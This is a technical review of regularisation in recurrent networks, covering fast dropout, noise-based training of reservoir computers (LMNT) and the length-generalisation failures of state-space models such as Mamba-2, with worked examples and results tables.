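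In a network with many units, the spectral radius, which is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix, takes the place of w. If it is below 1 in a linear network, every stored value eventually fades. Pascanu and colleagues argue that a penalty on the absolute or squared recurrent weights can keep the spectral radius below 1 throughout training. This prevents the gradient from exploding, but it makes stored information decay exponentially. Such a network cannot hold long-term memories or generate sequences by itself.

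An LSTM's memory is less exposed to weight decay because the memory cell does not pass through a weight matrix, but weight decay can still affect the gates. If all the weights and biases of a forget gate shrink to zero, the gate settles at 0.5 and the cell loses half its content at every step. The AWD-LSTM still did better with weight decay than without it, so a mild pull towards zero can do more good than harm.

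### Fast dropout carries a mean and a variance

Bayer and colleagues wanted to regularise plain recurrent networks without this pull, so they adapted fast dropout, which Wang and Manning had introduced for feedforward networks earlier in 2013. Fast dropout treats each unit's value as uncertain and tracks its mean and variance instead of drawing a mask.

A unit receives a weighted sum of many inputs, each of which dropout might remove, and such a sum is approximately normally distributed. If input x_i has mean μ_i and variance s_i², the sum a has

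```
E[a] = q Σ_i w_i μ_i
V[a] = Σ_i w_i² ( q(1 - q) μ_i² + q s_i² )
```

where q is the keep probability. (Bayer and colleagues write p for it.) The first part of the variance comes from dropout on these inputs, and the second passes on uncertainty from earlier layers or steps.

The example in the first section had four units with activations 2, 1, 3 and 4, weights 1, 2, 1 and 0.5, and q = 0.75. The mean of the sum is 6.75, as before. The activations have no variance of their own, so V[a] is 0.1875 × (4 + 4 + 9 + 4) = 3.94, which gives a standard deviation of 1.98. The mean and variance replace the sixteen possible masks.

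The program then calculates the mean and variance of the unit's output, using a close approximation for tanh. Rectified linear units allow an exact calculation, but they made learning unstable in early trials. In a recurrent network the inputs include the previous state, so the mean and variance from each step are used in the next step's calculation.

Fast dropout makes training deterministic but still accounts for the uncertainty that random masks would cause. In the earlier example of a cell that starts at 3, ten fresh masks with q = 0.5 and rescaling almost always erase the value, but its mean is still 3 and its standard deviation is 96. Fast dropout carries the mean and standard deviation forward, so no training pass uses an erased value, and the gradient reflects how much the uncertainty harms the prediction. However, the normal distribution it assumes is a poor fit for such a skewed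 value, so the method works best when each sum has many inputs.

### Three regimes

The gradient of the training loss J for one weight has two parts:

```
∂J/∂w_i = (∂J/∂E[a]) q μ_i  +  2 δ w_i ( q(1 - q) μ_i² + q s_i² )

with δ = ∂J/∂V[a]
```

The first part is ordinary training on the mean. The second acts as a regulariser and resembles the gradient of weight decay, 2λw_i, where λ is a fixed strength. Here the strength differs from weight to weight, depends on the data and can be negative. Its sign depends on δ, which measures how the loss would change if the sum became more uncertain:

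- If δ is positive, uncertainty raises the loss, and the regularising part shrinks the weights.
- If δ is negative, uncertainty lowers the loss, and the weights grow.
- If δ is zero, the regularising part vanishes.

Suppose an output unit predicts whether a musical note is sounding, the note is sounding, and the unit's summed input has a standard deviation of 2. If the mean is 3, the unit would give the note a probability of 0.95 without noise, and the noise lowers the average to 0.87. When the prediction is nearly right, as it is here, the method therefore shrinks the weights, as weight decay does. When the unit is confidently wrong, for example with a mean of −3, the noise raises the average probability from 0.05 to 0.13, so the weights grow.

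Because the sign can change, fast dropout has no fixed pull towards zero. Bayer and colleagues go further and write that the regularising part vanishes at any minimum of the training loss. That is not true of every loss. For a linear output a with target z, the average squared error is

```
E[(z - a)²] = (z - E[a])² + V[a]
```

so δ is always 1 and the pull towards zero never stops. Bayer and colleagues' own squared-error example uses only the mean of the output, which leaves out this term. Their experiments used sigmoid outputs and a log-likelihood loss, for which the argument holds better.

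### Four collections of music

The experiments used four collections of polyphonic music: Bach chorales, folk tunes (Nottingham), classical piano pieces (Piano-midi.de) and orchestral music (MuseData). At each step, a network with one layer of tanh units predicted which of 88 notes would sound next. Bayer and colleagues tried 32 random combinations of settings per collection and reported the test score of the one that did best on validation data.

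Ognawala and Bayer (2014), in *Regularizing Recurrent Networks*, later tested other regularisers on the same music. The scores are average negative log-likelihoods per step, so lower is better:

| Regulariser | Bach chorales | Nottingham | Piano-midi.de | MuseData |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.58 | 3.43 | 7.58 | 6.99 |
| Fast dropout | 8.01 | 3.09 | 7.39 | 6.75 |
| Penalty on absolute or squared weights | 8.83 | 3.70 | 7.78 | 8.62 |
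| Noise added to recurrent weights at each step | 8.92 | 3.56 | 7.66 | 8.40 |
| DropConnect on recurrent weights, fresh masks | 8.48 | 3.49 | 7.65 | 7.98 |
| DropConnect on recurrent weights, one mask per sequence | 8.55 | 3.57 | 7.67 | 8.00 |

Fast dropout did best on all four, improving on the unregularised network by between 2.5% and 10%. But the rows come from three studies. Bayer and colleagues took the unregularised scores from earlier work, and Ognawala and Bayer reused the first two rows. Ognawala and Bayer's own networks for the chorales and folk tunes had 200 units, compared with 400 for fast dropout. On MuseData, all eight methods they tried scored about a point or more worse than the unregularised network, which suggests that the set-up differed more than that all eight methods were harmful.

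The comparison among Ognawala and Bayer's own methods is safer. The penalty on weight size came last on three of the four collections, as the argument about fading memories would predict. The spectral radius fits that argument less well, because it kept growing slowly under a penalty on squared weights but stopped growing with noise or DropConnect. The scores are also weak evidence about memory. On the chorales, the best network with fresh DropConnect masks dropped 92% of its recurrent weights at each step, so it probably made little use of the distant past.

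Bayer and colleagues also tracked the spectral radius during training on the chorales. With fast dropout it rose sharply and then fell slowly to a stable value, while in unregularised networks it never passed a certain limit. They took this as a sign that fast dropout lets weights grow while errors are large. Scaling may explain part of the rise, since the formula for the mean multiplies every recurrent weight by q, which is 0.8 at the dropout rate of 0.2 chosen for the chorales. At that rate, a linear network needs a spectral radius of 1.25 to retain as much as an ordinary one with a radius of 1.

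All four of the best fast-dropout networks used dropout on their recurrent connections, at rates of 0.2 to 0.4. This is only weak evidence that the dropout helped. The search covered six rates and only one was zero, so four rates picked at random would all be nonzero about half the time.

### Reservoir computing and ridge regression

A reservoir computer avoids the pull on its recurrent weights by never training them. Wikner, Harvey and colleagues (2022), in *Stabilizing Machine Learning Prediction of Dynamics*, use one to forecast a changing physical system from its measurements u_t. With their settings it computes

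```
r_t = tanh(A r_(t-1) + B u_t + c)       reservoir state
û_(t+1) = W s_t                         prediction
```

The features s_t are a constant, the current input, the reservoir state and the squares of the state's entries. A, B and c are random and fixed, so the memory does not depend on anything the model learns. The same is true of the dynamic Boltzmann machine, whose decay rates are fixed. Training adjusts only the readout W, and because the prediction is linear in W, we can solve for the best W directly.

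The usual regulariser is ridge regression, also called Tikhonov regularisation, which is weight decay for the readout. It minimises the average squared error over T training steps plus β‖W‖², the sum of the squared weights times a chosen strength. If the columns of S are the feature lists and those of V the correct next measurements, the solution is

```
W = (V Sᵀ / T) (S Sᵀ / T + β I)⁻¹
```

A larger β makes the readout less sensitive to the reservoir but cannot make the reservoir forget faster.

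The difficulty comes after training, when the model has to forecast from its own output instead of the real measurements it received at every training step. The training data cover only the states that the real system visits, so a small error moves the model to states where the data do not constrain the readout. If such deviations grow, the forecast diverges or settles into a pattern unlike the real system's. *Slow-spectrum preshaping for reservoir computing* (2026) describes the same failure as an unstable direction transverse to the learned set.

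This is different from chaos, in which small errors grow even in a perfect model. The forecast of a chaotic system always diverges from the true state, but a good model still produces the right statistics, which Wikner and colleagues call the climate.

### From noisy inputs to a penalty

One remedy is to add noise to the training inputs and leave the targets clean. The reservoir then visits states slightly off the real path, and the readout learns to lead back to it. Wikner and colleagues call this reasoning heuristic, since training doesn't include the feedback loop. *Emergence of a stochastic resonance in machine learning* (2022) also found that noise in the training data can improve both short-term and long-term forecasts. The drawback is that the noise passes through the reservoir, so testing each noise level requires running the whole reservoir again.

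Linearized Multi-Noise Training (LMNT) replaces the noise with its average effect. The derivation starts from a hypothetical training set with many noisy copies of the data. The average squared error over these copies is exactly the sum of two parts: the squared error of the prediction from the average features, and the variance of the prediction.

Three assumptions make the variance easy to calculate. The number of copies is infinite, the noise is small enough for the features to respond linearly, and the reservoir has forgotten any noise more than K steps old. The features at step j are then

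```
s̃_j ≈ s_j + √β Σ_k G_(j,k) γ_k ,   k = j - K + 1, ..., j
```

where γ_k is the noise at step k, scaled to a variance of 1, and β is the actual variance. The matrix G_(j,k) contains the derivatives of the features at step j with respect to the input at step k. Noise at different steps is independent, so the cross terms average to zero, leaving

```
penalty = β × average over j of Σ_k ‖W G_(j,k)‖²
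```

In the formula for W, this changes βI to βR, where R is the average of Σ_k G_(j,k) G_(j,k)ᵀ. The program calculates R once, from clean data, then rescales it to try each new strength. With K = 1, the method becomes Jacobian regularisation, which penalises only the response to the latest input.

A reservoir with one linear unit shows how LMNT differs from ridge regression. If r_t = λr_(t-1) + u_t, noise from m steps ago reaches the state multiplied by λ^m. The penalty on a readout weight W is then βW²(1 + λ² + λ⁴ + ...). The sum is 1.56 for λ = 0.6 and 10.3 for λ = 0.95, so for the same W, LMNT penalizes the unit with the longer memory 6.6 times as much, while ridge regression penalizes both equally. The unit with the longer memory also collects more signal, so the best W depends on how much that signal reduces the training error relative to the penalty, but training changes only W and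 leaves the unit's memory as it was.

### Tests on a chaotic system

Wikner and colleagues tested the methods on chaotic waves produced by the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, measured at 64 points. They used a small reservoir of 500 units, to make stability hard to achieve, and trained it on 20,000 steps. The unit of time is the Lyapunov time, the time a small error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, which is 83 steps here.

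A forecast counted as stable if the model's steps stayed close to what the true equation would produce over 192 Lyapunov times. The valid time is how long the forecast's error stays within 20% of the typical distance between two states of the system.

| Regulariser | Stable forecasts out of 1,000 | Median valid time (Lyapunov times) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.05 |
| Jacobian | 0 | 0.25 |
| Ridge | 565 | 0.71 |
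| Jacobian and ridge | 1,000 | 2.88 |
| Input noise and ridge | 1,000 | 4.24 |
| LMNT (K = 4) and ridge | 1,000 | 4.27 |

LMNT and input noise perform equally well within the margin of error, as they should if the approximation holds. But LMNT is easier to tune, which matters because the best settings lay close to the boundary where some forecasts become unstable. Wikner and colleagues chose the settings using the same forecasts they report, so the perfect stability scores are somewhat inflated, as they are for every method in the table.

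The results for other values of K support the explanation that noise has to act through the memory. Median valid time rose from 2.88 with K = 1 to 3.92, 4.04 and 4.27 with K = 2, 3 and 4, and stayed at 4.27 with K = 5. The spectral radius was 0.6, so a disturbance in a linear reservoir would mostly fade within four or five steps. A reservoir with a longer memory would need a larger K. For the linear unit above, K = 4 captures 98% of the full penalty when λ = 0.6 but only 34% when λ = 0.95.

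Calculating R from just 20 of the training steps, or only once at the average input, worked as well as using all of them. The single calculation gave a valid time of 4.30. The derivatives therefore hardly changed over the training data, probably because the small input weights keep tanh near the middle of its range, where it is almost linear. Wikner and colleagues report results only for this equation, but they write that tests on others, including the three-variable Lorenz system, led to the same conclusions. In preliminary work, LMNT also kept a hybrid model of the atmosphere stable for more than a decade of simulated time.

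### Where the small-noise approximation fails

The best noise variance in these tests was 10^−7.4, a standard deviation of 0.0002 for inputs whose own standard deviation is 1. At that level the linear approximation is very accurate. Larger noise also changes the average values of the features, an effect LMNT leaves out. For example, tanh(1) is 0.76, but adding normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the input lowers the average output to about 0.69. The averages of the squared features change too, because the average of a square grows with the variance.

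Even for small noise, dropping this shift takes an extra assumption, because the shift and the penalty are both proportional to β. Wikner and colleagues argue that the shift's effect cancels because the shift multiplies prediction errors that average to zero and are unrelated to it. That is plausible for a readout that fits well, but less so for one that makes systematic errors.

LMNT would therefore be a poor substitute for dropout, since setting an activation to zero is a large disturbance. Fast dropout can handle large disturbances because it calculates the mean and variance after the squashing function. But it treats the inputs to each unit as independent, while LMNT accounts for how one disturbance affects many features together.

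*Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) reports that recurrent networks trained with noise can perform best when the noise is still present, and that more training noise sharpens this preference. It suggests that this happens because training pushes units towards saturation, where the noise has less effect on their activations. A linear approximation is also least reliable at saturation.

The penalty also depends on the kind of noise. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) calculates penalties for several kinds of noise on hidden units. Noise that grows with a unit's activity gives a penalty that leads a network to form separate modules, while additive Gaussian noise reduces to ordinary weight decay and does not.

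### Ridge regression and the amount of data

*How more data can hurt* (Zhang, Roque dos Santos and Cornelius, 2024) showed that more data can make forecasting models unstable in next-generation reservoir computing. This method builds its features directly from the present and a few past measurements, without a recurrent network, and fits the readout by ridge regression.

The task was to predict which of three magnets a swinging pendulum would come to rest at. Accuracy improved with more training trajectories until, past some number, every forecast went to infinity. The fit to the true motion kept improving throughout, so ordinary overfitting did not cause the divergence.

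The failure came from large learned weights of opposite sign on the present and previous velocity, which nearly cancel in the data because successive velocities are almost equal. For one of the velocities, these weights were 13.9 and −14.2 after training on 100 trajectories, and 109.6 and −110.0 after training on 1,000. With the time step of 0.01 and all other terms ignored, the first pair makes a small deviation shrink, while the second makes it grow by about 5% per step, or more than a hundredfold in 100 steps.

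The instability arises partly because Zhang and colleagues' original formula adds up the errors over all trajectories but leaves the penalty fixed, so more data weakens the penalty relative to the errors. Increasing the penalty's strength in proportion to the amount of data eliminated the instability, provided the starting strength was suitable. Wikner and colleagues' formula averages the errors, so it already includes this correction.

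Input noise of constant strength also worked for any amount of data, but only if the strength was within a narrow range. A strength of 0.00008 was too low to prevent the instability, 0.0001 gave the best results, and accuracy fell quickly above that.

Ridge regression can also make forecasts less accurate. *Reservoir computing with large valid prediction time for the Lorenz system* (2025) found that forecasts from noise-free data stayed accurate longest when the penalty was close to zero. That result concerns short-term accuracy on a system with only three variables, so it does not contradict the failures of unregularised reservoirs on the 64-point waves.

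*Data-Specific Hyper-Parameter Design* (2026) identifies a more general problem with ridge regression, which shrinks a feature according to its variance and not its usefulness. If the only informative feature has a variance of 0.01 and is unrelated to the others, a readout with β = 1 keeps 0.01 / 1.01, or about 1%, of its contribution. Input noise avoids this if the feature is a scaled-down copy of the input, because the scaling reduces the noise as much as the signal.

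It therefore matters where the noise is added. *Distinguishing indistinguishable attractors* (2026) slightly modifies Wikner and colleagues' noise training by adding the noise to the stored reservoir features just before the regression. This takes much less computation, but it changes the method more than it seems to, because independent noise of variance s² on every feature adds s²I to the average of SSᵀ/T, which is the same as raising β by s². On average, the modified method is just ridge regression, which left 435 of 1,000 forecasts unstable in Wikner and colleagues' tests.

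### A noise penalty on trained recurrent weights

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics*, examined what happens when the recurrent weights are also learned. Because their network is linear, averaging over the noise on its state gives an exact penalty at any noise strength. The task is to output a sum of past inputs, with each input's weight decaying at a rate c*. After the first phase of learning, the network behaves like a single memory with its own decay rate c.

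If the weights into and out of the memory stay fixed at 1, the best decay rate is

```
c = c* √(1 + σ²) / (2 - √(1 + σ²))
```

where σ² is the strength of the noise relative to the input. Without noise, c equals c*. At σ² = 0.44 the best memory fades 1.5 times as fast as the task requires, and at σ² = 1.25 three times as fast. From σ² = 3 upwards there is no best rate, and training makes the memory fade faster and faster until nothing remains. The reason is that a slow memory accumulates noise as well as signal, so the penalty is proportional to σ²/c.

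The noise in this model is always present, so faster forgetting is the right response. If someone used the same penalty only as a regulariser and then ran the network without noise, its memory would be too short for the task.

If the network can also change its input and output weights, it can avoid this trade-off by amplifying the input and scaling down the output by the same factor. This makes the noise negligible and leaves the decay rate at c*. But weight decay on the input and output weights limits this rescaling, and above a critical noise level the optimal output is zero. For weak weight decay of strength κ, the critical level is about 1/(2c*κ), so doubling κ halves it.

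When training changes only the readout, as in a reservoir computer, the memory's decay rate stays fixed. The readout adapts by relying more on the directions of the state that have less noise.

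## State-space models: varying the state from which training starts

State-space models have a linear recurrence, like the network that Vastola and Rajan analysed, but they are full language models and can overfit to the length of their training texts. A model trained on short texts, always starting from a zero state, may predict well up to that length and then fail. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, attribute this to recurrent states that never occur in training, and they largely solved the problem by starting training sequences from nonzero states. There is strong evidence that this remedy works, but the explanation is less certain because experiments from 2026 show that the learning rate, weight decay and dropout on the inputs also affect how well a model handles longer texts.

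### Memory without a squashing function

A state-space model computes

```
h_t = A_t h_(t-1) + B_t x_t        recurrent state
y_t = C_tᵀ h_t                     output
```

A_t determines how much of the old state remains, B_t determines what the model writes into the state, and C_t determines what it reads out. The model applies no squashing function to the state. S4, an early model of this kind, uses the same A, B and C at every step. Its output is therefore a weighted sum of past inputs with fixed weights, which can be calculated for all steps in parallel. Mamba and Mamba-2 compute these quantities from the current token (a word or part of a word), so the models can store some tokens and ignore others.

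In Mamba-2, A_t is a single number α_t for each head, one of many separate memories in a layer. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stuffed Mamba*, write the update in a form equivalent to

```
α_t = exp(-Δ_t e^a)
h_t = α_t h_(t-1) + Δ_t B_t x_t
```

where a is a learned number and Δ_t is a positive number computed from the token. If e^a is 1, a Δ_t of 0.01 keeps 99% of the old state and writes the new token weakly. A Δ_t of 3 keeps 5% and writes the token 300 times as strongly. One number thus does the work of an LSTM's forget gate and input gate.

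Linear attention stores associations between keys and values in a matrix:

```
S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t k_tᵀ
o_t = S_t q_t
```

In linear attention, each token adds a value v_t under a key k_t, and a query q_t retrieves the values whose keys resemble it. This is the same recurrence with A_t fixed so that stored values do not decay. *FG²-GDN* (2026) notes that the stored sum can grow without limit and that its entries interfere with each other more as the text gets longer. Gated linear attention adds a decay factor, which makes it similar to Mamba-2.

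Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trained all these kinds of model except S4 and plain linear attention. They used no dropout, only weight decay and gradient clipping. Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization*, later added dropout to Mamba-2, but they applied it to each layer's input, not to the state.

### Failure beyond the training length

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu detect the problem by calculating perplexity separately for each position in a text, averaged over many texts. Later positions have more context, so their perplexity should be no higher than that of earlier ones. They define a model as generalising to a longer text if its perplexity beyond the training length never rises above the lowest value it reached within that length.

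Models trained on short sequences failed this test, and larger models needed longer training sequences to pass it. The amount of training also mattered. A Mamba-2 model with 85 million weights, trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, failed only after training on more than about 13 billion tokens. That is 7.5 times the compute-optimal amount (the amount of data that gives the best model for a fixed amount of computation). Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model with 370 million weights, trained on sequences of 512 tokens. As training went on, it got better at retrieving information within that length and slowly worse beyond it, as expected from overfitting.

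The range of states can depend on the length of the text. Suppose the state is a single number that starts at 0, and each token multiplies it by α and then adds 1. If α is 0.99, the state levels off at 100 and is within 1% of that value after about 460 tokens. If α is 0.9999, the state approaches 10,000 but reaches only about 1,850 after 2,048 tokens and 5,590 after 8,192. A model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens would never have read this state at more than a fifth of its final value.

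The state also drifts in real models. In the released Mamba-2 model with 130 million weights, the standard deviation of the state almost doubled between tokens 2,048 and 8,192, mostly because of a few heads. *Mamba Modulation* (2025) reports a larger change in the version with 1.3 billion weights. On a collection of books, the largest state norm rose from 161 after 2,000 tokens to 876 after 8,000, then levelled off at about 1,200.

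### Effective Remembrance and the unexplored states hypothesis

Buitrago Ruiz and Gu also wanted to know how much a model's predictions depend on distant tokens. Their measure, Effective Remembrance, compares the prediction after a full text with the prediction after the same text without its first t tokens:

```
EffRem_T(t) = ½ Σ_w | q(w | x_0 ... x_T) - q(w | x_t ... x_T) |
```

Here q is the probability that the model gives to each possible next token w. The result is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after the full text, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 after the shortened text, the result is 0.3.

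At the end of 8,192-token texts, four times the training length, the largest Mamba-2 model's predictions still depended heavily on the first few tokens. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu conclude that the model had overfitted to the states that occur early in a text. Comparing predictions with and without the first tokens cannot establish this by itself. Removing 100 tokens leaves 8,092, so both predictions come from states well outside the training range, where any small change might have a large effect.

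They combine these findings in the unexplored states hypothesis, which holds that recurrent models fail on long texts when their training has covered only some of the states that long texts produce. With enough training, a model fits the states it has seen so closely that it handles others badly. This would explain why training on short sequences and training for a long time are both harmful. The hypothesis also implies that a large state is harmless if the model has trained on similar ones.

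### Four ways to start a sequence

If the hypothesis is right, a model should not need long training texts, only starting states like those that long texts produce. Because the recurrence is linear, a starting state h_(-1) simply adds one term to the usual result:

```
h_t = (state when starting from zero) + A_t A_(t-1) ... A_0 h_(-1)
```

With α = 0.9 in every step, less than 0.003% of the starting state remains after 100 tokens. With α = 0.9999, 99% remains. A different starting state therefore has a lasting effect only on slow memories, which are also the ones most likely to drift. Unlike a fresh dropout mask on the state, it disturbs the memory only once. (The state noise in recursive reasoning models returns in every round.)

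Buitrago Ruiz and Gu continued training the released Mamba-2 models for 100 steps, about 0.02% of the original training, with four kinds of starting state:

1. Random noise: every entry comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance throughout the model.
2. Fitted noise: the mean and variance match those of recent final states, separately for each head.
3. State passing: each sequence starts from the final state of an unrelated sequence in the previous batch. With probability 0.1, the program uses zero instead, so the model also practises starting without context.
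4. Truncated backpropagation through time: the program cuts a long text into chunks and starts each chunk from the final state of the one before, but sends no corrections back across the cut.

All four apply only during training. The results depended on the size of the model:

| Starting state | 370 million weights | 780 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Slight improvement | Failed | Failed |
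| Fitted noise | Clear improvement | Clear improvement | Failed |
| State passing | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens |
| Previous chunk's final state | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens | Worked up to 32,000 tokens |

After 500 training steps with state passing, Mamba-2 models trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens could process sequences of 128,000 without a rise in perplexity. Mamba-1 needed 1,000 steps. State passing also worked for gated linear attention and for RWKV-6, another recurrent language model.

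The extra training alone cannot explain these results, because the two larger models still failed after the same number of steps with random noise. As a further check, Vasylenko and colleagues trained the largest Mamba-2 model on another 500 million tokens in the ordinary way, and it still could not retrieve a fact from a text of 16,000 tokens.

State passing and truncated backpropagation performed almost equally well, so the starting state did not need to come from the same text. But state passing still exposes the model to the effects of long inputs, because the state it passes on may itself have started from an earlier sequence. If the program resets each state independently, a chain of sequences linked this way averages ten sequences, or about 20,000 tokens.

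### Why arbitrary noise is a poor substitute

Fitted noise has the right mean and variance for each head, but its entries are independent, while the entries of a real state depend on each other. Suppose a state has two entries, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.99. The difference between them has a variance of 0.02, but with independent noise the variance would be 2. Training with this noise would prepare the model for large differences that hardly ever occur and give it too little practice with states in which both entries are large.

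The state of one Mamba-2 head is typically a matrix of 128 by 64 numbers, and each token adds the product of a column and a row to it. Independent noise does not reproduce the structure this creates. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu suggest that dependencies between entries become stronger in larger models, which would explain why fitted noise failed only in the largest, but they did not measure these dependencies. A test could use noise that matches the correlations between entries as well as their variances.

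In a smaller model with 125 million weights, random noise of moderate strength did extend the usable length, while weak noise had no effect and strong noise hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues found a similarly narrow range for input noise in reservoir computing, although their noise had to keep a forecast near the real path, whereas here it has to move the state to places that the training texts do not reach.

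### Tests that need a long memory

A model that ignored everything further back than its training length would also have stable perplexity on a long text, so stable perplexity does not prove that a model uses the earlier text. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore ran three tests in which the answer depends on distant tokens.

The BABILong benchmark scatters the facts needed to answer a question through a long text. A Mamba-2 model with 780 million weights scored reasonably well on it at lengths of up to 256,000 tokens after training with state passing or truncated backpropagation. The improvement persisted after fine-tuning on the task without either method.

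In passkey retrieval, the model has to find a five-digit number in repetitive filler text. The experiments used fitted noise for this test because each training sequence ends just after revealing the number, so its final state is an unsuitable starting state. After fine-tuning on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the model with 780 million weights retrieved the number perfectly at 256,000 tokens. Fitted noise at least doubled the length that models could handle, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The filler is easy to ignore, though, so the model only has to remember a small amount of information for a long time.

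In the last test, small models trained from scratch on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens had to copy random sequences of 300 tokens. State passing raised the share of characters they copied correctly from 27% to 47%.

### Stuffed Mamba and the failure to forget

Chen and colleagues had already proposed a different explanation in 2024. In their view, the state has so much capacity that a model can store everything in a short training text and never has to learn to forget. On a longer text, old and new information interfere with each other.

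The model retrieves token s from its state by using a C_t that matches B_s. This returns x_s without interference only if B_s is at right angles to the B vectors of all other stored tokens. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but a third vector such as (0.71, 0.71) overlaps with both, so reading the first token also returns 0.71 times the third. Mamba-2's B vectors have 128 dimensions, so they allow at most 128 tokens without overlap. A model can tolerate some overlap, but the error grows unless older tokens fade.

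Chen and colleagues show eight heads from one layer of a Mamba-2 model, three of which still retained more than 99.7% of the first token after 8,000 tokens. They then made the model forget without retraining it. In one method, they multiplied α_t by 0.9999 at every step, which cuts retention after 8,192 tokens to 44%, and weakened new entries by a quarter. This reduced the failure on long texts but somewhat worsened performance on short ones. Subtracting the contribution of old tokens from the state also helped.

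They also trained models of several sizes on sequences of different lengths, and counted a model as able to forget if its loss stayed below a set limit on texts of a million tokens. The necessary training length rose in proportion to the size of the state, with an almost perfect fit. For the model with 370 million weights, the fitted line gives roughly 60,000 tokens. That was the largest model in the fit, because the next size up still failed at the longest training lengths they could afford. (Chen and colleagues give the original training length of the released Mamba-2 models as 8,000 tokens, whereas Buitrago Ruiz and Gu give 2,048. The fit does not depend on this, but the interpretation of the retained first token does.)

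The two accounts share many predictions, including that training on short sequences leads to failure and that larger models need longer training sequences. State passing succeeded with sequences of 2,048 tokens, far below Chen's threshold. This seems to favour Buitrago Ruiz and Gu's account, but it may also fit Chen's, because starting from a full state could teach a model to forget even on a short text. After state passing, Effective Remembrance for distant tokens fell and the state stopped drifting, as one would expect if the model had learned to forget. Both hypotheses may therefore describe the same failure, in which the model does not learn to forget because its training leaves some states unexplored.

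### Evidence from 2026 on state size and learning rate

In *Probing Length Generalization in Mamba via Image Reconstruction*, Rathjens, Schiewer and colleagues (2026) tested the role of state size in small Mamba models that read patches of a drawing in random order and then reconstruct it. Reconstruction was best at about twice the maximum training length and collapsed beyond about four times that length. Longer training sequences helped, but larger states made no difference, so the group could not reproduce Chen's result.

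A further test complicates the idea that training on short sequences keeps a model from learning to forget. The models read 16,384 patches of one drawing and then patches of another. After 8,192 patches of the second, the model trained on up to 1,024 patches showed only the second drawing, but the one trained on up to 4,096 still showed traces of the first. These tiny models may have had states too small to store even a short sequence, so all of them may have had to learn to forget. In that case, forgetting was not enough to prevent the collapse.

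Mamba-2 can fail to retrieve information even when its state has room for it. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) gave models a name and then a phone book, so the models only had to store one number. They still did poorly on long phone books. Marking the right entry with a single word more than doubled one model's accuracy, and artificially raising Δ_t for the digits of the right number made it nearly perfect. The gates had opened for the wrong tokens because information about which entry mattered reached them only in later layers. This is a retrieval failure, not specifically a failure of length generalisation.

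The most direct challenge to the unexplored states hypothesis comes from *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026). It studies a much simpler model, a one-layer linear recurrent network with a state large enough to store its whole training sequence. Training on T steps determines how the network weights the last T inputs but not how it weights older ones. Suppose T is 2 and the correct weights are 1 for the current input and 0.5 for the previous one. Two networks that weight an input from k steps ago by 0.5^k and by 0.1 × 1.1^k + 0.9 × 0.433^k both fit these weights perfectly. An input from 50 steps ago has almost no effect in the first network, but its weight in the second is 11.7.

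The solution that training finds depends on the learning rate. At the two lowest rates shown, the network's predictions stayed close to the best possible on sequences of 10,000 steps. At higher rates, where the training loss no longer fell smoothly, every network failed beyond the training length, and raising the rate further made the failure worse. The training length was the same throughout, so it cannot fully explain these failures. But Mamba-2 keeps α_t below 1, so its memory cannot amplify old inputs in this way. The result shows that exposure to a limited range of states makes failure possible, but it does not show that the learning rate caused the failure in Mamba.

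Kamber and Parhi also tested released Mamba models on texts of 131,072 tokens. Perplexity rose in all the Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 models, in some by orders of magnitude. Mamba-3 also trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, but its perplexity was only 8% to 12% higher in the second half of the text than near the end of the training length. That difference is too small to separate from noise. The new design may explain why Mamba-3 did better, but it had also trained on only 100 billion tokens, compared with 300 billion for the older models, and longer training makes a large rise in perplexity more likely.

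In *Learning Length-Extrapolatable Recurrent Models*, Jiang (2026) rescales the gradient as it passes back through earlier states, without changing the forward calculation. This improved performance at up to 128 times the training length. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that corrects stored values instead of only adding new ones, overfits the strength of its updates to the training length. A version with decay remained nearly stable.

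### Dropout on the input to each layer

Vasylenko and colleagues tested ordinary regularisers. Each Mamba-2 layer normalises its input and then multiplies it by a matrix to obtain x_t, B_t, C_t and Δ_t. They applied dropout between these two operations, with a new mask for each token. As in Zaremba's recipe for LSTMs, the mask disturbs information passing up through the layers and never sets the recurrent state to zero. It can still change how much the model forgets, because Δ_t depends on the masked input.

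Transformers usually apply dropout before the normalisation, which causes a mismatch between training and testing. Inverted dropout preserves the average of the activations but makes them more variable, and the normalisation then divides by this larger spread. If the mask covers the whole input, a dropout rate of 0.2 shrinks the average by about 11% in training but not at test time. Moving the mask after the normalisation avoids this. The VPAD variant also rescales and shifts the activations to preserve their variance.

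They continued training the Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion weights on sequences of 2,048 tokens. The table gives scores out of 100 for finding one fact in a long text and for RULER, a broader set of long-text tasks:

| Regulariser in continued training | One fact, 16,000 tokens | One fact, 32,000 tokens | RULER, 2,000 tokens | RULER, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
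| Weight decay | 0 | 0 | 42.0 | 0.7 |
| Dropout before normalisation | 11.8 | 0 | 50.7 | 2.6 |
| Dropout after normalisation | 100 | 22.8 | 48.9 | 13.7 |
| VPAD | 100 | 45.0 | 50.9 | 13.3 |

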